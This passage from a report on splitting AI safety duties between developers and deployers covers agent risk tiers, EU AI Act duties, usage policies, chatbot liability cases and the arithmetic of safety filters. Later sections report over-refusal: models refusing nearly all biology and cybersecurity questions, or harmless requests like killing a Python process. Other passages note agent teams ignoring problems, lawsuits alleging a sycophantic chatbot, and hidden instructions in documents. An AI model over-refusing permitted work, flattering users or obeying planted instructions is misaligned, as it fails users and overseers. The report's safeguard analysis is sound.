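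Supporters of model-level rules reply that some outputs are dangerous no matter who asks for them, and that it is more efficient to deal with those once, before the model reaches thousands of products. Suppose 10,000 companies build products on one model, and 99% of them install a good filter against instructions for making nerve gas. A person who wants the instructions can still choose among 100 unprotected products, so the filters barely slow him down. The same coverage would work well against ordinary mistakes. If 99% of the companies checked their chatbots' answers about refunds, roughly 99% of customers would benefit, because nobody goes looking for a chatbot that gets refunds wrong.

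Who is better placed to act, the developer or the deployer, therefore depends on whether someone is searching for the weak point and whether anyone can recognise the harm from the output alone. A recipe for nerve gas is dangerous on any website, so the developer should deal with it. A claims summary that leaves out an operation looks normal until someone compares it with the file, which only the insurer has. Hacking falls between these cases. The developer can see that a program breaks into a network but not whether the network's owner asked for it, so the developer may have to rely on evidence about the customer as well as the request.

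The essay's warning is strongest when companies assume that a good result on one scale means a good result on the other. A model that is safely below every biological threshold may still misread a benefit applicant's file, and an insurer's thorough testing of its claims summariser does not make the underlying model any less useful to a hacker.

### Agents and their permissions

The dispute is harder to separate into models and uses when a model can act. An agent is a system in which a model pursues a goal by using tools. It can search a database, send an email, change a record or pay a bill, then look at the result and decide what to do next. Its uses depend on which tools are connected to it. If the insurer connects its claims summariser to the payment system, the summariser becomes a claims agent, although the model is the same and the stated purpose, "help with claims", has hardly changed.

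*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) offers a way to account for an agent's permissions when assigning its risk tier. An assessor scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, five of which relate most directly to permissions.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person is involved in every action | The agent acts and a person can step in | Nobody oversees it in real time |
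| Action authority | Reads or advises | Creates or changes content | Carries out transactions in full |
| System reach | One internal system | Several internal systems | Outside systems or several domains |
| Reversibility | Full | Partial | None, or the effects cascade |
| Data sensitivity | Public | Internal or confidential | Regulated or extremely valuable |

The others cover the scope of the agent's decisions, how its actions build on each other, how many people a failure could affect, its memory, its control over other agents, what it could infer by combining data, and how data could leak. The assessor also places the agent on a five-step scale of autonomy, from an agent that acts only on command to one whose user can only watch. A single score of 3, or the top step of the autonomy scale, puts the agent in the high-risk tier. An agent that scores 1 on everything is low-risk, and most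 others are medium-risk.

Liu and colleagues chose this rule so that averaging could not hide a serious danger. They also use the average to help separate the low tier from the medium tier, but under their published rules it never changes the result, because an average of 1.5 requires at least one score of 2 or more, and any such score already takes the agent out of the low tier.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the method on seven typical kinds of agent. They rate four as high-risk, three as medium and none as low. Even a programming aid that only suggests the next few words of code is medium-risk, because it remembers the session and sees internal files. Puzzlingly, the payment agent gets a 1 for action authority, the score for reading and advising, although they describe such agents as carrying out purchases and payments. A score of 3 would move it from medium to high. They acknowledge that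 scoring is subjective, and the profiles are illustrations rather than assessments of real systems. But if they can apply their own rubric this loosely, a busy product team will probably do worse.

The insurer's claims agent reveals another difficulty. The scores below are invented, and cover three ways of setting it up.

| | Recommends a payment; a handler makes it | Pays up to €200 after a day in which a handler can cancel | Pays any amount at once |
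|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Action authority | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Data sensitivity | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Tier | High | High | High |

All three versions of the agent are in the high-risk tier because they read medical records, but the insurer's controls greatly reduce how much it could lose. Suppose the agent makes 10,000 payments a year and 1% of them are wrong. If the average wrong payment is €1,500, the unrestricted version costs the insurer €150,000 a year. With a €200 limit on each payment, the same number of wrong payments costs at most €20,000. If handlers also cancel half of the wrong payments during the day's delay, the loss is at most €10,000.

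Liu and colleagues anticipate the complaint that their rule is too strict. They mention that Britain's National Health Service introduced software that listens to consultations and writes the notes, despite its high-risk features. They reply that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one. This principle is a good reason to look closely at an agent, but a poor way to choose its safeguards. The insurer would do better to respond to each high score separately, with strict access controls for the medical records, a limit on payments and a delay before money leaves the account. It should also rescore the agent whenever someone connects a new tool.

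### Agents that work together

Companies increasingly divide a job among several agents. Suppose the insurer rebuilds its pricing tool so that one agent collects doctors' letters, another extracts the diagnoses and a third calculates the premium. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, the rule against splitting up a high-risk system also covers agents that coordinate through linked actions, so even the agent that only collects letters would count as part of a high-risk system. An agent that books the underwriters' meeting rooms would not count, because it is separable and contributes nothing to the price.

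ARC gives a team the highest tier of any agent in it. This rule is simpler and does not depend on a legal list of purposes, so it would also cover a team that handles claims. But it assumes that a team is no more dangerous than its most dangerous member.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) studied why teams of AI agents can act less safely than one agent working alone. On software and consulting tasks, much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists know from human groups. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored or deflected problems. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinating agent publish a safety specification for the others, but letting agents discuss the work in a group chat or criticise each other's output did not reliably help.

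If a letter about another patient gets into an applicant's file, the collecting agent may leave the problem to the extracting agent, which may treat the name as already checked. An assessor who tests the three pricing agents one at a time could easily miss this. The insurer could make one agent responsible for matching every letter to the applicant, then put a misfiled letter into a test case and see whether the agents still produce a premium.

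## Dividing duties between developers and deployers

A sensible principle is to assign each duty to whoever can see the risk and act on it. The insurer can put a misfiled letter into a test case because it has the letters and knows whose they are. The developer of the underlying model has no access to them, but it can study how the model handles many other documents. By the same principle, the appliance retailer should keep its returns policy up to date, and the developer should stop the model from giving instructions for making nerve gas.

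### When each party sees half the risk

The principle is harder to apply when neither party knows the whole risk. Suppose the developer has found that its model leaves an important fact out of 0.5% of summaries of short documents, but out of 5% of summaries of documents over 100 pages. The insurer doesn't know this, but it does know that 3,000 of the 10,000 claims files it handles each year are that long, and that a summary that leaves out an operation can cost a claimant €30,000.

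| | Files a year | Omission rate | Faulty summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short files | 7,000 | 0.5% | 35 |
| Long files | 3,000 | 5% | 150 |
| All files | 10,000 | 1.85% | 185 |

If the insurer tried the summariser only on short files, it would expect 50 faulty summaries a year and get 185. The developer could not have predicted that number either, because it has never seen the insurer's files. Each party therefore has a duty to tell the other what it knows. Once the insurer has the developer's figures, it can ask handlers to read the long files in full. These make up 30% of the files, and reading them would deal with 150 of the 185 faults. The developer should still try to repair the model, since one repair would help every customer with long documents.

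It is fairer to base duties on what a company could have found out at reasonable cost than only on what it knew. Otherwise, a developer could avoid duties by never testing its model on long documents. A large developer would be expected to run such tests, while a retailer may only need to ask its chatbot fifty common questions before launch.

### What each party can do

Both parties have several ways to reduce the risk from the claims summariser.

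| Party | Measure | Use in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Testing | Measure omissions by length, language and type of document |
| Developer | Documentation | Publish the results and warn about long files |
| Developer | Usage policy | Require a person to review any refusal of a claim |
| Developer | Account enforcement | Warn or suspend customers who ignore the policy |
| Developer | Tools for customers | Supply filters, logs and a way to link each statement to a page in the file |
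| Deployer | Choice of use | Decide whether to summarise claims at all, and which ones |
| Deployer | Configuration | Split long files and restrict which records the model can open |
| Deployer | Staff training | Show handlers real examples of missing facts |
| Deployer | Review | Have handlers read the original documents before refusing |
| Deployer | Complaints | Trace a complaint back to the summary and tell the developer |

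Deployers can easily undervalue complaints. If three insurers each receive one complaint about a missing operation, each may put it down to bad luck. The developer could suspect a fault in the model if it heard about all three, but it relies on the insurers to pass them on.

### What two developers require of their customers

A developer can set conditions for all its customers through a usage policy, which they accept along with the contract. New versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies took effect in November 2026. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies extra conditions to AI recommendations about individuals in eleven areas. A qualified person with the authority to change the recommendation must "meaningfully review" it before anyone relies on it, and the individual must be told that AI helped produce it. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibit tools that give others tailored advice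 requiring a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". They also prohibit "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review".

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Qualified review of advice on a person's rights, or of documents for them to sign | Licensed professional if the advice requires a licence; human review of high-stakes actions |
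| Health | Qualified review of diagnosis, treatment and triage | Same as for law |
| Finance | Qualified review of personal investment and tax advice, and of credit decisions | Same as for law |
| Employment | Qualified review of screening, ranking, hiring, pay and evaluation | Human review of high-stakes actions |
| Telling the person that AI was involved | Required in all these areas | No general requirement |
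| Decisions in the person's favour | No review needed for some, such as paying a claim in full | No exception |

Anthropic's conditions are more precise than OpenAI's. Anthropic defines a qualified person as someone with the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field, and a licence where the law requires one. OpenAI does not define "appropriate involvement" or "human review", so a clerk who approves every recommendation without reading it might satisfy its policy. But OpenAI's list of high-stakes actions includes transactions and submissions, so it better suits agents that file forms or move money.

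Anthropic's exception for favourable decisions is sensible. An insurer can pay a claim in full on the model's recommendation, but a qualified person must review a refusal or a reduced payment. This protects claimants without delaying full payments. The exception for internal summaries that are not themselves the final recommendation is less convincing. A handler who refuses a claim after reading only the summary has formally made the decision, so the policy may impose no conditions on the summary, even though it determined the outcome.

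The scope of Anthropic's conditions has also grown. In 2025, Anthropic's *usage policy update* applied them only to output that consumers see, not to dealings between businesses. The current text covers anyone who uses the model to make a high-risk recommendation, including an employer that ranks CVs for its own use. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications, but such an employer now has to arrange a review by a qualified person and tell the applicants.

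A requirement for human review is hard for a developer to enforce. A request to choose the best five of forty CVs looks the same to the developer whether or not the personnel officer later reads all forty. Anthropic can warn, restrict or cut off a customer it suspects of a breach, but a missing review is far harder to detect than a request for malicious software.

OpenAI used to review customers' products before launch. Its policy changelog shows that it stopped making customers wait for approval in October 2022 and stopped requiring them to register their applications two weeks later, relying on monitoring instead. It now requires prior approval for services that give third parties direct access to its models, and for national security and law enforcement uses, but not for ordinary products that use its models. The retailer therefore doesn't have to wait for approval, but it may be the only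 party to examine its chatbot before customers use it.

### The gap that the Center for American Progress found

In February 2024, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, examined how developers protected people who used their models through other companies' products. These products, such as a retailer's website, connect to the model through an application programming interface (API). The study, *Generative AI Should Be Developed and Deployed Responsibly at Every Level*, described the safety measures in developers' own products as "still minimal" and the requirements for products built through APIs as "almost nonexistent".

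Six months later, the Center for American Progress again reviewed the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta. *To Implement AI Responsibly, Third-Party Deployments Must Require Safeguards* found that none of the six had made the changes the think tank recommended. For example, people who used ChatGPT could report a bad answer to OpenAI, but people who used Snapchat's My AI, which ran on OpenAI's technology, reported it to Snapchat, which didn't have to forward the report. All six developers offered safety tools, but only Microsoft reviewed customers' requests to weaken its abuse monitoring. The think tank worked from public documents, so its findings are better evidence of what developers required than of what they enforced.

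The two current usage policies show some progress on the think tank's four priorities.

| Recommendation in 2024 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Let users report problems to the developer as well as the deployer | Anthropic gives an email address for harmful outputs and counts its customers' users as its own; neither policy makes deployers forward complaints |
| Turn safety tools on by default | Anthropic runs real-time safeguards, and some customers can apply for adjusted ones; OpenAI supplies moderation tools, but its policy does not make deployers use them |
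| Publish standard reports on violations and enforcement | Anthropic publishes examples of misuse, which is less than the comparable statistics the think tank wanted |
| Give deployers clear safety documentation | EU law now requires most model providers to document their models for firms that build on them |

Complaint handling has improved least. Someone who gets dangerous advice from a wellness app may not know which company's model produced it, so they have little use for a developer's email address. Developers could fix this cheaply by requiring every product to include a reporting button that sends them a copy of each complaint. Personal details would need to be removed before the copy is sent, since a complaint about a health app may reveal an illness.

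### Open-weight models

A developer cannot suspend the account of someone who has downloaded a model and runs it on their own computer. The Center for American Progress found no details of how Meta would enforce its usage policy for its open model Llama 2, and warned that people could disable such a model's safety features. The developer may be able to sue a well-known company that breaks the licence, but it will probably never identify an anonymous user.

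The developer's duties therefore fall mostly before release. It can test the model, remove dangerous material from the training data, as Moonshot did, and explain what the model does badly. The deployer has to supply its own filters and install fixes. If the developer publishes a version that handles long files better, the insurer's old copy will keep leaving out operations until someone replaces it.

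Open weights also have advantages for a careful deployer. The insurer can keep medical records on its own computers, and nobody can change the model without its knowledge after testing. Many firms instead rent an open model from a hosting company. That company can suspend customer accounts, so it should take on some of the enforcement that the developer cannot do.

### Deployers' duties under the EU AI Act

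Suppose the insurer buys a finished pricing tool from a vendor instead of building its own. The vendor is then the provider and the insurer is the deployer of a high-risk system. From 2 December 2027, Article 26 of the AI Act will require the insurer to:

- use the tool according to the vendor's instructions;
- assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
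- ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the tool, and suspend it and inform the vendor and the authorities if it may present a serious risk;
- keep the tool's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as it controls them;
- tell applicants that the tool makes or helps to make decisions about them.

An employer must also inform workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system in the workplace. Under Article 27, public bodies and companies that use AI to assess credit or price life and health insurance must assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. (Reporting of serious incidents has its own rules.)

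Most of these duties concern things only the deployer controls, such as who checks the premiums and how much time they have. But the duty to follow the vendor's instructions is less useful if those instructions are incomplete. For example, if they don't mention that the tool misreads handwritten doctors' letters, the insurer can follow every instruction and still overcharge applicants whose doctors write by hand.

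### How a deployer becomes a provider

Article 25 gives a deployer a provider's duties in three situations, which the European Commission summarises in its draft guidelines. The examples are invented.

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Rebranding: the deployer puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market | The insurer sells policies through the vendor's pricing tool and renames it "InsurerPrice" |
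| Substantial modification: the deployer makes a major change to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk | The insurer retrains the tool to use data from fitness trackers, which the vendor's assessment did not cover |
| Repurposing: the deployer changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk | The personnel department uses a general chatbot, sold only for drafting, to rank job applicants |

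The insurer would then have to set up risk management, write technical documentation and have the system assessed for compliance before using it. If the insurer has rebranded the tool, a contract can leave these duties with the vendor, which knows far more about how the tool works.

The original provider normally has to cooperate with the new provider and give it the information it needs. But the original provider does not have to hand over the documentation if it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. For example, suppose a vendor excludes every high-risk use in its chatbot's terms and marketing. An insurer that used the chatbot to rank applicants would have all the duties of a provider but little of the information needed to carry them out.

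The exception is still defensible, because the vendor never offered to support recruitment. The insurer can avoid the problem by buying a tool that its vendor sells and documents for recruitment. It is less clear what happens when a single personnel officer pastes in CVs against company rules. The Commission's separate guidelines on Article 25 should explain whether an employee's unauthorised use can make the company a provider.

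### What model providers must tell the firms that build on them

Since August 2025, Article 53 of the Act has required providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to firms that build the models into their own systems. (Providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027.) It must help those firms to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, which include:

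- the tasks the model is meant to perform and the kinds of system it can be part of;
- its usage policy, licence and release date;
- its architecture and number of parameters (weights);
- the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs;
- the technical means needed to integrate it;
- the type and origin of its training data, where applicable.

The list does not include error rates. A developer could state the maximum document length without disclosing that the model's summaries become ten times less reliable after page 100. The general duty to explain limitations arguably covers that fact, but an insurer should not rely on that interpretation. It can ask the developer for error rates before signing and, whether or not it receives them, test the model on its own long files.

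The Act exempts models released under a free and open-source licence from this documentation duty, unless they are powerful enough to pose "systemic risk". This spares volunteers and small laboratories some paperwork. But firms that use open models have the most safety work to do themselves, and the exemption gives them a weaker legal claim to the information that would help them do it.

### Who pays when a chatbot is wrong

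In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia decided who was responsible for a chatbot's mistake. Jake Moffatt wanted to fly to Toronto after his grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Another page on the same website said the airline did not give the reduction after travel, and the airline refused his claim.

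Air Canada argued it was not liable for information its chatbot gave. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the website against another. It awarded him about C$812, including interest and fees.

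The decision is a strong warning to the appliance retailer, whose chatbot might make a similar mistake about returns. Its legal weight is limited because a small-claims tribunal does not bind other courts. It also does not settle how a deployer and a developer should share the loss. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and no technology supplier was a party to the case.

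Eight US states filed lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026 that put a developer's own liability at issue. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia brought separate cases in their own courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states coordinated, used the same lawyers and filed complaints with long identical passages.

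The eight states suing OpenAI rely on consumer protection law. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they allege OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety and designed it to be too agreeable and to simulate compassion, so that users would trust it and stay longer. They want changes to the product, civil penalties and damages. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can demonstrate that the models are aligned with human values. Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it has built protections for children and wants policies that cover the whole industry.

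These are allegations, and the courts have yet to rule on them. A clear victory for the states would show developers whether public claims about safety can make them liable under ordinary consumer law. It would not settle how to divide liability between two companies, because OpenAI both develops and deploys ChatGPT. It chose the design, wrote the safety claims and dealt directly with the users. If a school bought access to the same model and launched a homework helper under its own name, a court would have to separate the model's faults from the school's choices. More states have sued OpenAI. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports a case that also names the chief executive, and Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports another in November.

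Contracts can move some of the cost between companies. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic use disclaimers to shift liability to users. A contract between the retailer and a developer does not stop a misled customer from suing the retailer. It may determine whether the retailer can then recover the money from the developer, and many standard terms will prevent this.

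The retailer probably cannot negotiate those terms, but an insurer with a large order might be able to. The insurer should ask for known failure rates, notice before the model changes, access to logs, a named contact for urgent problems and a fair division of losses. Notice of changes may be the most valuable of these, since the insurer's tests apply only to the version it tested. For high-risk systems, Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider and its suppliers about the information and technical access the provider needs.

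### Four responsibilities inside the company

A company can accept a duty and still fail to carry it out because every employee assumes a colleague is doing it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models addresses this problem by dividing responsibility for risk among four roles. The code is voluntary, and this part is for developers of the most powerful models, but the division is useful in any firm.

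| Responsibility | What it involves | In a large developer | In a retailer with 25 employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company manages risk, and stepping in when it does so badly | A committee of the board | The owner, who reads a one-page report every three months |
| Ownership | Managing the risk day to day, including the response when something goes wrong | Heads of research and product | The head of customer service, who can switch off the chatbot |
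| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners of the risk and checking that their measures work | A chief risk officer and staff | The website manager, who reads 50 conversations a week |
| Assurance | Giving the overseers an independent view of whether the whole arrangement is adequate | Internal audit and outside experts | An outside consultant, for one day a year |

Assurance means checking whether monitoring would catch the chatbot's mistakes. The website manager, who monitors the chatbot's answers, might read 50 conversations every week and find nothing wrong, while most complaints arrive by telephone and never reach her. The consultant should test her method, for instance by comparing her notes with the telephone complaints.

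The code also calls for a healthy risk culture, which the European Commission describes as a reasoned and balanced approach to risk. If the owner praises the head of customer service only for avoiding bad answers, she can earn that praise by blocking too many answers, so the quarterly report should include the number of customers who gave up or had to phone after a refusal.

A very small firm will have to combine some responsibilities. In a business with three people, the person who runs the chatbot may also have to read the weekly sample. Someone else should do the yearly check, because nobody is well placed to notice what their own method misses. If the firm cannot afford a consultant, it could swap checks with another small business that uses a similar chatbot.

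## Safeguards and the mistakes they make

The head of customer service responsible for the risk of the retailer's chatbot can choose from many safeguards. Almost all of them let some harmful requests through and block some legitimate ones. Adding safeguards usually reduces the first kind of mistake and increases the second, so she needs to know how often each happens and how much harm it does.

### From the request to the reply

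Suppose a customer asks the health insurer's claims agent to pay a physiotherapy bill. The agent can read files and make small payments. Seven safeguards could apply to this request.

| Safeguard | How it works on the claim | Where it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Access rules | Only a customer who has logged in can use the agent | Any tier, if the product handles personal data or dangerous subjects |
| Input filter | A small model reads the request and stops it if it looks abusive or off the subject | Any tier, if the product is open to the public |
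| Trained refusals | The main model declines harmful requests, as its developer trained it to | All tiers, since they come with the model |
| Limits on tools and data | The agent can open only this customer's file and pay at most €200 | Any agent; tighter in the high tier |
| Output filter | Another check reads the reply before the customer sees it | Public products, and any subject where one bad reply could do serious harm |
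| Human review | A handler reads the file before the insurer refuses the claim | The high tier, and other decisions that seriously affect someone |
| Notice to the user | The page tells the customer that the agent is AI and how to reach a person | Any product that talks to people |

The insurer's drafting assistant needs only a few of these safeguards, because an employee reads every letter before sending it. The pricing tool needs nearly all of them. Its input filter should check the doctors' letters as well as the application form, since either could contain hidden instructions.

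Models were once trained mostly to either answer in full or refuse, which works badly for questions that both a worried parent and a poisoner might ask. OpenAI now trains its models to consider the safety of the answer more than the intent of the person asking, a method it calls safe-completions. A model can then say which cleaning products to keep apart without giving details that would help someone cause harm. OpenAI found that this improved safety compared with an older model trained to refuse, especially on questions whose answers could be used for good or harm.

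A deployer that adds its own filter can define what to stop with a blocklist of forbidden requests, an allowlist of the tasks the product is for, or both. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) compared these options at Uber, using test messages for four imaginary assistants. With only a blocklist, the filter caught 87.2% of attacks but just 14.5% of harmless requests outside the assistant's job, such as asking a banking assistant to book a flight. With a revised allowlist, it caught at least 96.8% of attacks and 93.5% of out-of-scope requests, and wrongly blocked 3.6% of legitimate messages. Using both lists raised the share of legitimate messages blocked to 8.2% and slightly lowered overall accuracy.

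The test favoured the allowlist because the researchers had used the same list to label the messages. Still, the result is a good reason to try every new rule on ordinary requests. Uber does this by first running a filter in "shadow mode", where the filter records what it would have blocked but blocks nothing. The retailer could do the same for two weeks and read the flagged questions.

### Layers that fail separately

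Suppose the insurer has two filters, each of which misses 10% of harmful requests. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, the first filter misses 100. If the second filter's mistakes are unrelated to the first's, it catches 90 of those and only 10 get through. If it misses the same requests as the first, all 100 get through and the second filter adds no protection.

Two filters that learned from the same examples will probably miss much of the same harmful content. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the company trains its models' biology refusals separately from its filters "to decorrelate our safeguards". *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, developed at Anthropic, which combines a filter that reads the text of a conversation with a probe, a simple detector that reads the main model's internal calculations. The two seemed to pick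 up different signs of harm, so the combination could protect better than either alone.

Safeguards of different kinds are even less likely to fail together. The €200 limit on the claims agent works even if every filter has misread the request. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, recommends such a mixture for public bodies, including role-based access, workflow review and logging. Xavier also proposes that organisations set triggers in advance, so that stricter controls start automatically when certain abilities emerge or certain incidents occur. The framework is untested, but with a trigger in place, the insurer would at least not have to debate during an emergency whether to tighten controls.

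Using two independent filters also blocks more legitimate requests. If each filter stops 1% of legitimate requests and either can block a request alone, together they stop almost 2%. The insurer could block only the requests that both filters flag, which would reduce the share of legitimate requests blocked to 0.01%. But then 19% of harmful requests would get through instead of 1%, because a request would need to get past only one filter.

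People who set out to defeat filters sometimes succeed, so a deployer should plan for some harmful requests to get through.

### The arithmetic of a filter

A filter can be very accurate and still be wrong about nearly every request it flags. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. The filter then flags 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, so about 98% of its flags are wrong.

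| | Harmful requests | Legitimate requests | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 100 | 999,900 | |
| Flagged by the filter | 95 | about 5,000 | 1.9% |
| Still flagged after a second check | about 86 | about 100 | 46% |

The filter's flags are mostly wrong because legitimate requests are far more common than harmful ones. If 10,000 of the million requests were harmful, the same filter would flag 9,500 of them and about 4,950 legitimate ones, so 66% of its flags would be right. A vendor that tests the filter on equal numbers of harmful and legitimate requests will report that over 99% of its flags are right. The deployer therefore needs to estimate how common harmful requests are in its own product before it can judge whether the vendor's figure applies there.

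The second check in the table keeps 90% of the correct flags and 2% of the wrong ones. It spares about 4,900 people a needless refusal but lets through nine or ten more harmful requests. It also makes human review practical. At two minutes per flag, reviewing all 5,095 flags would take 170 hours, while reviewing the remaining 186 would take about six. Without the second check, 98 out of 100 flags are false alarms, and a reviewer would probably start dismissing them without reading.

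### Setting the threshold

Most filters give each request a score, and the deployer chooses the score at which to block. A lower threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more legitimate ones. The table compares three invented settings for the same million requests, assuming that each wrong block costs $5 in lost business and wasted time.

| | Lenient | Medium | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 80% | 95% | 99% |
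| Legitimate requests blocked | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Harmful requests missed | 20 | 5 | 1 |
| Wrong blocks | 500 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Total cost if each miss does $500 of harm | **$12,500** | $27,500 | $250,500 |
| Total cost if each miss does $20,000 of harm | $402,500 | **$125,000** | $270,000 |
| Total cost if each miss does $1 million of harm | $20,002,500 | $5,025,000 | **$1,250,000** |

The best setting for a safeguard gets stricter as the potential harm gets worse. If wrongly blocking a request costs *C* and missing a harmful one causes harm *H*, blocking has the lower expected cost when the probability that the request is harmful is greater than *C* ÷ (*C* + *H*). If *C* is $5, that threshold is about 1% when *H* is $500, but only 0.0005%, or one in 200,000, when *H* is $1 million.

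*H* should include only the harm that answering would add. If the information is on the first page of search results, refusing prevents little. *C* may be a few dollars for a customer who has to rephrase a question about a toaster, but far more for a doctor who needs to know about a poison. No filter can reliably distinguish a one-in-200,000 chance of harm from a one-in-a-million chance, so developers tend to block whole subjects to prevent the worst harms.

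Anthropic did this when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a range of requests that the company's cybersecurity filters block although it knows they are probably harmless. The margin was much larger than for any earlier model. In biology, the company at first blocked almost every question because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). That is consistent with the formula, though Anthropic has not published the values it would assign to *C* and *H*.

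Uber made the opposite choice for a product that can do less damage. Pal and colleagues compared five models as filters for one of Uber's agents.

| Model | Legitimate requests approved | Attacks wrongly approved | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49–67% | 11% | 81 ms |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77–84% | 12% | 168 ms |
| Qwen3-8B | 85–93% | 7% | 170 ms |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 96–99% | 7% | 150 ms |
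| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 99–100% | 15% | 95 ms |

Uber chose the last model, which let through the most attacks, because it blocked almost no legitimate customers and was fast enough. This is reasonable for an agent that helps people book rides but would be a bad choice for a filter against biological weapons.

### Over-blocking in practice

A single word can trigger over-blocking. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of "How to kill a python process", a programmer's question about stopping a program. A model that has learned to refuse questions about killing may refuse this one too.

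On average, the best filters now rarely make such mistakes. When Cunningham and colleagues ran Anthropic's new filter on real traffic without letting it block anything, it flagged 0.05% of requests, while the previous version had refused 0.38%. Both filters look for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so most people would never encounter them.

A chemist would probably run into a safety filter's mistakes. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an earlier filter wrongly flagged 1.5% of the questions in a standard chemistry test but 26% of those in a much harder one. Larger versions generally made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests that the filter lacked the expertise to tell advanced chemistry from dangerous chemistry.

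Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. But according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the testing firm Vals AI found that the model refused nearly 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity. Counting each refusal as a failure lowered the model's overall score only from 75.1% to 74.9%, but lowered its score on a test of graduate-level science from 93% to 56%. A deployer in medical research that looked only at the overall score would have expected the filters to have almost no effect, and then found the product close to useless.

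Some of this over-blocking was temporary. In August Anthropic rewrote the biology filter's rules with advice from experts, described harmless uses in more detail and retrained the filter. In the company's tests, about 85% fewer biology requests triggered it. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained restricted, though verified access can help specialists in those fields. Anthropic argues that without a crude filter it would have had to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months. The crude filter was clearly better for most customers, since few of them ask about biology.

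Anthropic also made each wrong block less disruptive. In its own apps, a blocked request goes to a less capable model, which usually answers it. OpenAI similarly lets people retry a blocked request on a weaker model. Companies that connect to Fable 5 through an API get a refusal unless they turn on the fallback to a less capable model, so a deployer should check the setting before launch. Anthropic also charges these companies for some requests that it refuses before producing any output, including those its biology filter stops, because it measures few wrong blocks in those categories.

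### More refusals do not mean better judgement

A model that refuses often may look safe without being good at recognising danger. To test this, *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) put each of 141 protein-design requests to 19 models five times. The requests came in 47 sets of three. Each set described the same task for an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous germ, and either a toxin or a protein from one of the most strictly controlled organisms.

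The models' refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The researchers measured judgement with Youden's J, which is 1 if a model refuses every high-risk request and no harmless ones, and 0 if it refuses both kinds at the same rate. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, but ranked only seventh in number of refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting high-risk requests. At least half of the models also gave hedged, partial help with some high-risk requests, which a count of refusals does not capture.

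The benchmark is better evidence of inconsistency than of safety. One of its high-risk requests asks for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, which could be an early step towards a treatment, so refusing it isn't obviously right. The models tested are from May 2026, and developers have since replaced several of them.

*BioFirewall* (2026) gives a simpler comparison, using genetic sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 83% of the toxin sequences and 38% of the harmless ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76% of the toxin sequences and 7% of the harmless ones. The difference on toxins could be due to chance, but the difference on harmless sequences is far too large for that. Opus 4.8 was therefore much more useful to a biologist and may have been about as cautious with toxins. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused no sequences in either group.

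Developers can reduce over-blocking through training, though this may also reduce safety. The figures below come from OpenAI's biology tests of its models without the filters it adds in its products.

| Model | Harmless requests wrongly refused | Severe requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 30.4% | 3.9% |
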